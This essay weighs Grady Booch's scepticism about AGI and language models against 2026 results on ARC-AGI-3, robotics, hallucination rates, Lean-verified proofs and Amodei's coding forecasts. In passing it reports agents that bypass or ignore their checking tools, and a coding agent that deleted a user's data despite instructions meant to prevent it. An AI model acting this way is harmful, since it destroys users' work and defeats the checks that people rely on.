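ARC-AGI-3 covers more of the abilities on Booch's list than any time horizon does. It is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal, then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs, so a player who tries everything until something works scores poorly.

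Models were hopeless at these games early in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. By September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results, including these:

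| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Some early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. That is still a large improvement in one generation of models.

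Astra's result is strong evidence that language models can learn in an unfamiliar setting, at least to some degree. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency. But it didn't select its human testers for skill at puzzles, and some of Astra's skill may come from training on similar games, which a company can do once a benchmark becomes famous.

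Astra's notes are good evidence of abstract reasoning. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and the order moves had to come in. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat and another to model the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Together, the programs combined an explicit model of a small world with a plan and a way of noticing mistakes. The human players had no such tools, so this test provides little evidence about whether Astra is better than people.

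The games are less convincing as a test of causal reasoning. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a player can find out what a button does by pressing it. Booch told Marcus that he expected AI to take up the ideas of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies how to tell causes from correlations. This is hardest when the data are noisy and nobody can run the experiment, as when a doctor wants to know whether a drug helped a patient who might have recovered anyway. Astra's success shows that it can learn causes by experimenting in a predictable world, but it is weak evidence that Astra can infer them from noisy data without experiments.

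Planning has a similar split. Astra can plan dozens of moves ahead in a game, and METR's longest tasks require an agent to fix one problem after another. But OpenAI reports that agents in its research succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Choosing a worthwhile goal is also harder than planning towards one that someone else has set, which may be why METR found the models' evaluation designs useless.

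It is harder to judge from these results whether an agent knows what it doesn't know. An agent given a game without instructions hardly needs to discover that it lacks knowledge. The harder part of Booch's milestone is noticing a gap that nobody has pointed out. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on a knowledge test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, down from 92% for its predecessor. That is an improvement, but still a poor result for a machine that is supposed to recognise its own ignorance.

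ARC Prize says it is “not claiming that it is AGI”, because the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Booch predicted much of this progress, but he expected it to take decades, and some of it came within four years. His optimism about the individual abilities has held up well, and if anything he was too cautious.

### A crane, a street and a kitchen

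Booch's crane, street and kitchen tests all start with an AI that has learned to play video games. Astra meets that condition because it can learn a new game. To pass the rest of each test, the same system must work in a physical setting without engineers rebuilding it for each job. Its success rate must also be measured over many attempts, because a video of one good run doesn't show how often the robot fails.

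The software results help little with this. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and other areas, but with less robust data. METR found exponential growth in these other areas too, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A long horizon in software therefore doesn't imply a similarly long one for tasks in a kitchen.

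The crane is the closest of the three to a video game, because an operator can work one remotely with a screen and a few controls. Container ports have used automated cranes for decades, so machines already do a narrow version of the job reliably. But engineers designed those systems for particular cranes moving standard containers around a controlled yard. They don't show that an AI can carry a skill from one domain to another, which was Booch's point.

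Astra's way of learning would also be dangerous in a shipyard. It presses controls to see what they do, and ARC-AGI-3 lets it think between moves and restart a level after a mistake. A real load would keep swinging while Astra thought, and it could drop a section of a ship. Practising in a simulator would help, as it does for human operators, but the agent would then have to show that what it learned there still worked in wind and rain.

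The best evidence that machines can reliably handle the New York street in Booch's test comes from driverless taxis, which carry paying passengers in several American cities. They cope with pedestrians, roadworks and other drivers, which is a large part of finding one's way through a city. However, their makers built them for driving and prepare them carefully for each service area. The taxis are good evidence on the navigation part of the test, but they can't go into a shop, find the right milk and pay for it. Those tasks require hands and some judgment about what to buy when the shop has run out of milk.

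The kitchen comes closest to testing transfer in the way Booch wanted. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its π0.5 model could clean up kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it didn't always succeed at the first attempt. Coping with a new room is much better evidence of adaptability than repeating a movement in a factory. Later robots may well do better, but this was a company's demonstration of its own machine, and clearing dishes is easier than making a meal, which involves heat, knives and food that changes as it cooks.

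A cooking robot must be very reliable because errors add up. If a meal takes 40 steps and the robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the meal without a mistake only 45% of the time. To reach 95%, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes can succeed with lower accuracy per step, which is one reason Booch's interest in metacognition makes practical sense.

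On this evidence, reliable but specialised machines exist for the crane and street tests, while the promising demonstration in the kitchen involved something easier than cooking. None of these examples shows one system carrying its skills across all three settings, so the pizza bet isn't settled yet. Booch's tests are still useful, but they measure progress in robotics as much as in intelligence, since a person who had never learned to use their hands would also fail the kitchen test.

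### Whether agents are the missing architecture

In an agent, a control loop feeds the result of each action back to the language model so it can choose the next one, and a memory saves the model's notes for later use. If this simple arrangement is the way to join the parts of a mind, Booch's main reason for expecting AGI to take a long time no longer holds.

The harness results are the best argument that AGI could come earlier than Booch expects. Astra with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. These results support Booch's view that how engineers connect the parts can matter more than the size of a model. But the improvements came quickly, which counts against his timetable. OpenAI's *How enabling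 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an improvement that required changing only two settings.

Astra's maze programs also look a little like the design that Booch and his co-authors sketched in 2020. A neural network makes quick suggestions, an explicit program does a slow search, and the agent decides when it needs that search. They left open how a machine should make that decision. Astra seems to have learned a workable way to do so through training, at least for games.

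A sceptic can reply that the better harness mostly removed a handicap. The official one discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains, and letting the model keep that reasoning doesn't make it a new kind of system. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The sceptic can also cite Booch's definition of architecture as the decisions that are hardest to change, since a developer can switch two settings on or off in a minute.

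Booch also told Marcus that AI lacked “plasticity”, the ability to adapt across domains. A typical agent learns during a task by adding to its notes and files, while the model inside it stays the same. Good notes can help an agent a lot, as Astra showed, but a cook doesn't improve over 20 years mainly by taking more notes. If AGI needs that slower kind of learning, a better control loop alone won't provide it.

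Agents surely count as *a* cognitive architecture, since Booch included ChatGPT in his list of them. He also told Marcus that shared design patterns, such as the transformer, showed the field was maturing, and the agent loop has become another such pattern. Agents still struggle with open-ended judgment, and nobody has shown one passing Booch's three tests, so it is too early to call the agent loop *the* architecture. But his prediction that AGI is generations away requires integration to be slow work as well as unsolved, and in 2026 engineers made large gains in it within months, mostly by trial and error and without any theory of how a mind fits together.

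## Booch's charge that language models are unreliable and oversold

Booch complains that language models produce fluent text with no dependable connection to the truth. An agent acts on whatever its model produces, so one confident falsehood can spoil hours of work. He also complains that the people selling these models exaggerate so much that outsiders can't tell the sales talk from fraud. The two complaints need different evidence, because a company could describe an unreliable product honestly or oversell a reliable one.

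### What he said about unreliability

In his 2023 dialogue with Marcus, Booch said that ChatGPT “demonstrably produces bullshit at scale”. He was contrasting it with a dead scientist's avatar in the film *I, Robot*, which truthfully answers any well-formed question a detective asks. He then moved on without giving an example.

He gave his reasons in a later interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, available as an automatic transcript in Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*. The transcript is undated, but Booch mentions that AlphaFold's source code had come out that week, which suggests November 2024. He called language models “pretty freaking cool” but said they were unreliable narrators “by the very nature of their architecture”. He also called them “global scale bullshit generators” and stochastic parrots, a phrase critics coined in 2021 for programs that string likely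 words together without regard to meaning. He said that they neither reason nor understand.

Booch repeated the charge of unreliability in February 2026, in Oxide and Friends' *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026), but he had softened his position on reasoning. He now said that language models can do induction and deduction but are “architecturally incapable” of abduction, because they have no theory to build on. Even this narrower claim may be too strong, since GPT-6 Astra's program for predicting the patrols in its maze game came close to forming and testing a small theory.

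Both of Booch's phrases allow for a model that is right most of the time. An unreliable narrator, in fiction, is a storyteller whose account readers can't take at face value. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A model's wrong answers are a problem because they look like its right ones.

### Galactica and Yann LeCun

Booch told The Pragmatic Engineer that LeCun had blocked him on Twitter for repeatedly raising concerns about Galactica, Meta's language model for scientists. He recalled telling LeCun that the work was great but asking whether he realised its implications, a concern he said LeCun dismissed. Booch gave this account about two years later, and neither his original posts nor any reply from LeCun has surfaced.

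Meta launched Galactica on 15 November 2022, and LeCun promised the same day that it would turn a typed prompt into a paper “with relevant references, formulas, and everything”. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the tweet. Users soon found that Galactica made up papers, sometimes attributing them to real scientists, and wrote encyclopaedia entries on the history of bears in space. Meta withdrew the demo after three days, and LeCun complained that people could no longer have fun by “casually misusing it”.

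Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, later gave a more candid explanation, which Willison (2023) quotes. He said the team of eight was overstretched and had wanted to learn what scientists would ask. It released a base model “without checks”. Base models lack the further training that makes a chatbot more careful.

LeCun and Booch didn't disagree much about what such models can do. In 2023 LeCun wrote that they were useful writing aids but that nobody should expect them to reason like a person, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the AI Genius Who is Obsessed with LLMs*. He expected factual and controllable systems to come, but said they “just won't be auto-regressive LLMs”, which generate each word from the words before it. Booch says they quarrelled over the consequences of releasing Galactica.

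### How predicting words produces falsehoods

The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* describes training a language model as a “word-guessing game”. Engineers split a vast amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability p to the token that came next, its penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

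That formula does not measure truth. The network learns that Paris is the capital of France because many people have written it. An obscure scientist's birthday may appear in the training text once or not at all, and the network cannot infer it from any pattern. But it has processed millions of other birthdays, so it gives high probabilities to text that looks like a date. The program picks a date, and the sentence is as fluent as the one about Paris. The invented date then becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the model may add a matching star sign.

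Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), also shows mathematically that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or “I don't know”, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. With t at 75%, a mistake costs three points. OpenAI illustrated the effect of declining to answer by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

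| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and was only two points less accurate. This counts against Booch's claim that unreliability comes from the architecture, since both are language models and much of the difference is in when they answer rather than abstain. But the newer model still gave more wrong answers than right ones. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so these aren't error rates for everyday use.

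Hallucination rates are also easy to misread. For its knowledge test, Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to get right and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Astra's 51% therefore doesn't mean that half its answers were false. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and had a 51% hallucination rate would be wrong on about 20% of all the questions.

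Two OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that it was a major step for their experimental model to give no answer to the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, because an earlier model might have invented one. That is encouraging, but it is only one problem, and OpenAI chose the example.

People still run into invented facts in ordinary use. The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, writing as aphyr (2026), describes watching a conference speaker present a quotation and an article under his name, neither of which existed. He writes that he encounters such falsehoods nearly every day. He also thinks it silly to ask a model why it deleted a file. Its explanation is more generated text and may have little to do with what caused the deletion.

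### When the output has to be right

On 23 September 2025, Booch wrote on Bluesky that there is a "vast difference" in architecture between a system whose output must always be accurate and precise and one whose output can be good enough. He didn't mention AI, but the distinction explains how he can call language models unreliable and still use one. A viewer who gets a poor film recommendation can pick another film, but a payroll system that is wrong about one employee in a hundred causes the company a serious problem every month.

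As with the cooking robot, small error rates matter most in long tasks. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes them all only about 37% of the time. Now add a checker that catches and corrects some of the errors before the next step:

| Errors the checker corrects | Success rate per step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
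| Half | 99.5% | 61% |
| 9 in 10 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.99% | 99% |

Every row uses the same language model. An engineer who can't make the model more accurate can still make the whole system much more accurate, which is Booch's point about architecture.

The table is optimistic about checkers, though, because it assumes that the checker never rejects a correct step and that its blind spots differ from the model's. A second copy of the same model may well make the same mistakes. The table also assumes that the check always happens. In *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, Meijer describes models that bypass their tools out of overconfidence, make invalid requests to them, or ignore the results. If an agent decides when to use a calculator, the check is only as reliable as that decision. Ordinary software has to enforce the check, and for actions such as deleting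 records or sending money, it should also limit what the agent can do without approval.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best evidence that an unreliable language model can be useful. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write a proof that a computer can check step by step. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, however persuasive the argument sounds in prose.

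OpenAI's use of such checks grew quickly in 2026. In February, it shared its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, it announced that Astra had solved ten longstanding problems, and it released Lean versions of all ten proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that none contained “sorry”, the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof.

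On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI therefore published fewer than one family for every ten problems. It included only the results it considered significant, so this ratio isn't a success rate, but it shows why checking matters. A mathematician can tolerate many failed attempts if a computer can identify the correct ones.

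Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

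Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed into it, so a person still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians cared about. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland spoke to Scientific American about OpenAI's claims that one agent solved problems from a single prompt. He said people should treat those claims as unverified until others can use the model. A valid proof can't confirm them because it doesn't show how much help the model had.

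Another language model is a much weaker checker. When Melissa Lee, writing in The Conversation, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, its response described the result as a serious hallucination, according to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Because both models are unreliable, Lee could not tell whether the result or Sol's assessment was wrong without a formal proof or an expert's review.

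The manuscripts mostly apply Booch's point about architecture. OpenAI gets dependable proofs by combining a fallible model with a strict checker, and its warning covers work that hasn't been through the checker. But the manuscripts are also strong evidence against his harsher language, and they undermine "stochastic parrot" much more than "unreliable narrator." A machine that merely strung likely words together would almost never produce a long, original proof that Lean accepts, and OpenAI has published many.

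Few fields outside mathematics have a proof checker like Lean. Tests can catch many errors in software, but no program can verify that a medical summary includes the symptom that mattered, or that a precedent really supports a lawyer's argument. A person has to check, and the model saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the work.

### Hype, grift and money

On 13 November 2025 Booch wrote on Bluesky, “Any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift.” The line plays on Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Read literally, it means only that people can't tell such hype from grift, which doesn't accuse anyone of fraud. Booch names no company or claim in it, so nobody can test it directly.

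An episode from the month before shows what he might have meant. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published answers that he had missed. The researchers involved deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake, according to SoylentNews. Finding those papers was useful, and OpenAI could have advertised it honestly.

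OpenAI did better a year later, when it published the manuscripts along with its warning. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI's outside advisers had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts and not to turn mathematical results into marketing exercises. OpenAI followed some of this advice but didn't release the prompts. Some coverage also hyped the results. Engadget wrote that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group hadn't endorsed them.

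AI was widely used at the time of Booch's post, but the financial results were weaker. Altman had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Information reported that OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of that year and made an operating loss of about $7.8 billion. In a McKinsey survey published eight days before the post, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on the whole organisation's profit. OpenAI's sales have grown steeply since, so its 2025 loss is a poor guide to its current finances.

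Hundreds of millions of people keep using language models, and Booch himself finds Claude useful, so “grift” describes the product poorly. It better describes some of the promises, since a company that buys AI to raise its profits and then can't find the effect has reason to feel oversold. But weak profits don't prove fraud, because companies often take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Fraud also requires deceiving the buyer, and an executive who predicts AGI next year may be sincere but badly wrong.

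Booch's suspicion of hype also comes from his experience at IBM. After the company's Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, he led a year-long study of what IBM should do with the technology. By his account in the 2024 interview, he warned management not to hype it and contradicted a vice-president in front of the chief executive. IBM didn't invite him to join the Watson group. He had up to 35 people working on Self, his own architecture, until IBM realised that Watson was “bleeding cash” and, as he tells it, fired everybody except him. The story is one-sided and flatters him, but it shows that he made the same complaint about his own employer's AI.

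## Booch against Dario Amodei on automating software engineering

Booch's bluntest accusation of hype was against Amodei. On The Pragmatic Engineer in February 2026, the host, Gergely Orosz, read Booch a forecast that he attributed to Amodei: "software engineering will be automatable in 12 months." Booch called it "utter bullshit" and said that Amodei fundamentally misunderstands what software engineering is. Amodei's own wording was more cautious than the version Orosz read, but the two men still disagree.

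### What Amodei predicted

Amodei made the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026), in a session with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the Forum's transcript, he said “we might be six to 12 months away” from a model doing “most, maybe all” of what software engineers do “end to end”. That would be between 20 July 2026 and 20 January 2027.

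The sentence that Orosz read out seems to come from a social media user rather than Amodei. The episode's notes link to Small (2026), *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, which quotes the user writing those words and adding, “Yeah, we're cooked.” The user changed Amodei's “might” to “will” and dropped “most, maybe”. Booch then moved further from Amodei's words by addressing whether AI would eliminate software engineering, which Amodei hadn't claimed at Davos.

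Amodei attached hardly any conditions to his prediction. He didn't say whose engineers he meant, how reliable the model would have to be, or how much a person could help it. Small reports that he was unsure how fast the transition would happen because AI can't yet automate chip manufacturing or model training. But in the transcript, those doubts are about how quickly AI could speed up its own development once it can do engineers' work.

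He was clearer a few weeks later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. People had misunderstood his predictions, he said, because they ran together several very different milestones:

1. A model writes 90% of the code.
2. A model writes all of the code.
3. Models do 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
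4. Models do all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Companies need 90% fewer software engineers.

Amodei said engineers could still have jobs even when models can do all of today's tasks, by moving on to managing and other higher-level work. But he expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually. So although Booch misstated what Amodei had said at Davos, he was right that Amodei foresees something close to the end of the profession. Amodei also gave Patel a looser timeline for end-to-end coding, "one or two years", which would extend to early 2028.

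Amodei's record on this subject is better than Booch's reaction suggests. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in 12, according to Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that this hadn't happened even at Anthropic, though AI was perhaps writing most of the company's code. By January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, put the share at “pretty much 100%”, according to Fortune (2026). Daring Fireball had expected the forecast to look laughable on its anniversary, but concluded that 90% might well be true by then. The forecast was early by months, and it was about writing code, the part of the job that is easiest to count. Orosz told Booch that Amodei had been right about the forecast,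 and Booch didn't dispute it.

### Three golden ages

Booch's confidence comes from history. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that software engineering has had three golden ages, in each of which programmers thought in larger units than before:

| Period | What programmers mainly thought in | What they struggled with |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940s to late 1970s | Algorithms, the steps of a calculation | Complexity, and machines that cost more than the people using them |
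| 1980s and 1990s | Objects, as in Booch's own design method | Huge demand for software, and systems spread over many machines |
| Since about 2000 | Libraries, platforms and whole systems | Managing so much software, keeping it secure, and deciding what ought to exist |

In the 1950s, programmers panicked that compilers would destroy their work. They were also sure they could write tighter code by hand than any machine could produce. Compilers did make many of their skills obsolete. But there were only a few thousand programmers then, by Booch's estimate, and there are millions now. Cheaper software increased demand so much that by the late 1970s NATO and the American military were complaining of a "software crisis", because nobody could produce good software fast enough.

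Booch places AI coding tools in the third golden age, which started long before them. Programmers now have far more libraries than they can learn, and an agent helps them use one without studying it first. “Your tools are changing, but your problems are not,” he tells developers. He means that engineers still have to balance the laws of physics, the limits of known algorithms, a budget, the law and the abilities of a team, and to ask whether anyone should build the thing at all. Software can track where a person is at every moment of the day, for instance, but using a compiler or an agent doesn't settle whether it should. Booch says that nothing Amodei describes deals with such decisions.

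The history is good evidence against panic, but it covers only a few transitions, and the outcome depended on demand growing faster than productivity. If agents make each engineer five times as productive, demand for software has to grow fivefold for the number of engineers to stay the same. Demand did grow enough after compilers, personal computers and the internet arrived. It may not do so again, although people have underestimated it every time so far.

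Booch's own account also includes jobs that didn't survive. In the first golden age, different people analysed a system, programmed it, punched the program onto cards and operated the machine. The card punchers disappeared even though the industry grew enormously. A golden age for software could therefore be bad for people who currently write it.

### What Booch concedes

Booch does expect some job losses. He calls the delivery pipeline, the steps that take finished code to a running product, “low hanging fruit” for automation because it is messy and complicated and nobody enjoys it. He would rather ask an agent to set up servers than write the code for that, and he says people who do this work will lose jobs and have to retrain. He expects the same for people who build simple applications, such as a basic iPhone app, because customers can now prompt an agent to make one.

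He is delighted about that second change. Orosz described a neighbour, an accountant, who had used ChatGPT to write scripts for her team, and Booch compared people like her to the artists and gamers who took up personal computers in the early days. He distinguishes software that somebody will use once and throw away, for which he says “do what you want”, from software that has to endure. He believes engineers who can manage complexity in enduring systems will be in greater demand, and he advises everyone else to “move up a level of abstraction”.

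These concessions cover a good part of Amodei's list. Amodei gave Patel setting up clusters and environments as one example of end-to-end engineering, and this is close to what Booch calls the pipeline. Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a software engineer's job. When Patel suggested that software engineers also write long memos about a grand vision, Amodei answered that this was part of running a company, not of being a software engineer. Booch would consider at least some of the decisions behind such a vision central to engineering.

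Booch's definition could make his claim impossible to refute if "engineering" came to mean whatever work people still do. He has described software engineering as a balance of forces for much of his career, so he didn't invent the definition for this argument. But he needs to say what would change his mind. A reasonable test would be to give an AI agent a business problem, a budget and unhappy customers, and see whether it can decide what to build, deliver it and maintain it for a year without an engineer's help.

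Even if Booch is right that somebody has to weigh costs and ethics, that person needn't be a software engineer. A hospital manager could decide what a records system should do and leave an agent to propose the trade-offs. Booch would reply that the manager won't understand the technical consequences of choosing one design over another. That is often true today, but it matters less if the agent can explain those consequences well.

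### How an agent differs from a compiler

The weakest part of Booch's argument is his comparison of agents with compilers. A compiler carries out decisions that a programmer has already made. If a program adds two numbers, the compiler chooses the machine instructions for addition, but the programmer has already chosen which numbers to add and what happens if one is missing. An agent starts with a goal and makes many of those choices itself. It can pick a design, build it, run the tests, discover that the design was a mistake and try another. Earlier tools freed programmers to spend more time on design decisions. If agents take over those decisions too, there may be no higher-level work for programmers to move to.

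In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the AI he expects as able to take on a task lasting days or weeks and do it as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an early example. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says a person would normally have needed two to three days. Anthropic chose a flattering example, but no compiler has done this kind of work.

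A story Booch told The Pragmatic Engineer about his own work also undermines his comparison. He wanted to build an interactive diagram of the connections between people, like one he admired on a site about Victorian engineers. The site's author gave him the code, which used D3, a JavaScript library that Booch didn't know. He asked the AI code editor Cursor to build the simplest possible version with five nodes, studied the result, and then asked in English for the changes he wanted. He presents this as programming at a higher level, with English as the new language. But his English instructions didn't specify how to structure the program, so Cursor made those decisions.

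The difference also helps Booch's case in one respect. Programmers rarely read a compiler's output because a good compiler preserves the meaning of their program. English is ambiguous, so an agent has to guess what its user meant, and somebody has to check the guesses because language models can be confidently wrong. Booch could judge Cursor's code because he had decades of experience, which is why he keeps telling younger developers to learn the fundamentals.

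In *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, Marcus gives an example of what happens without that experience. A user trusted a coding agent's written instructions to prevent data loss but lost data anyway, and found that the instructions were “advisory, not enforcing”. An experienced engineer would have kept separate backups that the agent couldn't touch. That decision concerns the whole system and would have been necessary however good the agent's code was. Marcus, who says Booch has also attacked Amodei on X, accepts that coding agents can be astonishing in skilled hands. According to Fortune, Anthropic itself warned that securing Claude's actions in the real world was “still an active area of development”.

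Amodei thinks the need for skilled engineers may not last. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports that he compares the present to the "centaur phase" of chess, when a person checking a computer's moves could beat either a person or a computer playing alone. That phase ended, and today a human partner adds nothing to the best chess programs. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that checking an AI agent's work will be a permanent job. But chess has a fixed definition of winning, whereas people argue for months about what counts as success in engineering. Only some of them would count a faster program as a success if it violated customers' privacy.

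Booch also argues that agents only work on problems “people have done hundreds and hundreds of times before”, such as websites that store and display records. He adapts a line from *Hamlet* to tell Amodei that there are more things in computing than he has dreamt of. Booch's claim about agents was reasonable for earlier coding assistants, but it is now too strong. Claude's search for the debugging flag wasn't a standard web task. Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but a model that could only build familiar websites couldn't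 do this task at all.

Booch is likely to be right about systems whose failures are slow, rare or expensive to observe. Amodei told Patel that his remaining doubt concerns tasks whose results nobody can easily verify, and his first example was planning a mission to Mars. Booch worked on that when NASA commissioned him to think about an AI for long missions. He says he realised that NASA wanted HAL without “the kill all the astronauts use case”. He treated it as a systems engineering problem, because the software had to be part of a spacecraft and work with its crew. Amodei is almost certain that AI will learn to handle tasks that are hard to verify, but he is more confident about code that a program can test.

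### How much faster the work goes

Most of the figures on AI coding come from Anthropic, which sells it. They also measure quite different things:

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | More than 80% | The company's records of who wrote each line |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | A count of lines |
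| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | About 4 times | The median guess of 130 research staff |
| Total speed-up from coding models, February 2026 | 15–20% | Amodei's estimate to Patel |

Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's main codebase. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of it before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The 80% figure is lower than Cherny's “pretty much 100%” four months earlier, partly because of what the company counts. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experiments, and that other programs automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

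None of this shows who did the engineering. If an engineer decides what to build, chooses the design and rejects two bad attempts before accepting the third, Claude still gets credit for every line. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain, and it thinks its employees' guesses were somewhat too high.

Amodei's 15–20% is the most revealing number in the table because it is much smaller than the others and came from the person with the most reason to give a big one. Amdahl's law helps explain how it can be so small. If a tool speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time, for example, an agent that reduced that time to zero would make the whole job only 1.67 times as fast. By the same formula, a team would get a 20% speed-up from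 a tool that eliminated a sixth of its work. Amodei may have meant progress on AI models as a whole, which also depends on how many computers a company has, so his figure isn't a precise measure of engineers' time. Still, it fits Booch's view that writing code was never most of the job.

Amodei said the figure had been perhaps 5% six months earlier, and he expects it to keep growing as engineers remove bottlenecks. By June the slowest step at Anthropic was human code review. The company now has Claude read every proposed change first, and it calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That makes it a useful safeguard, though it would have missed the rest.

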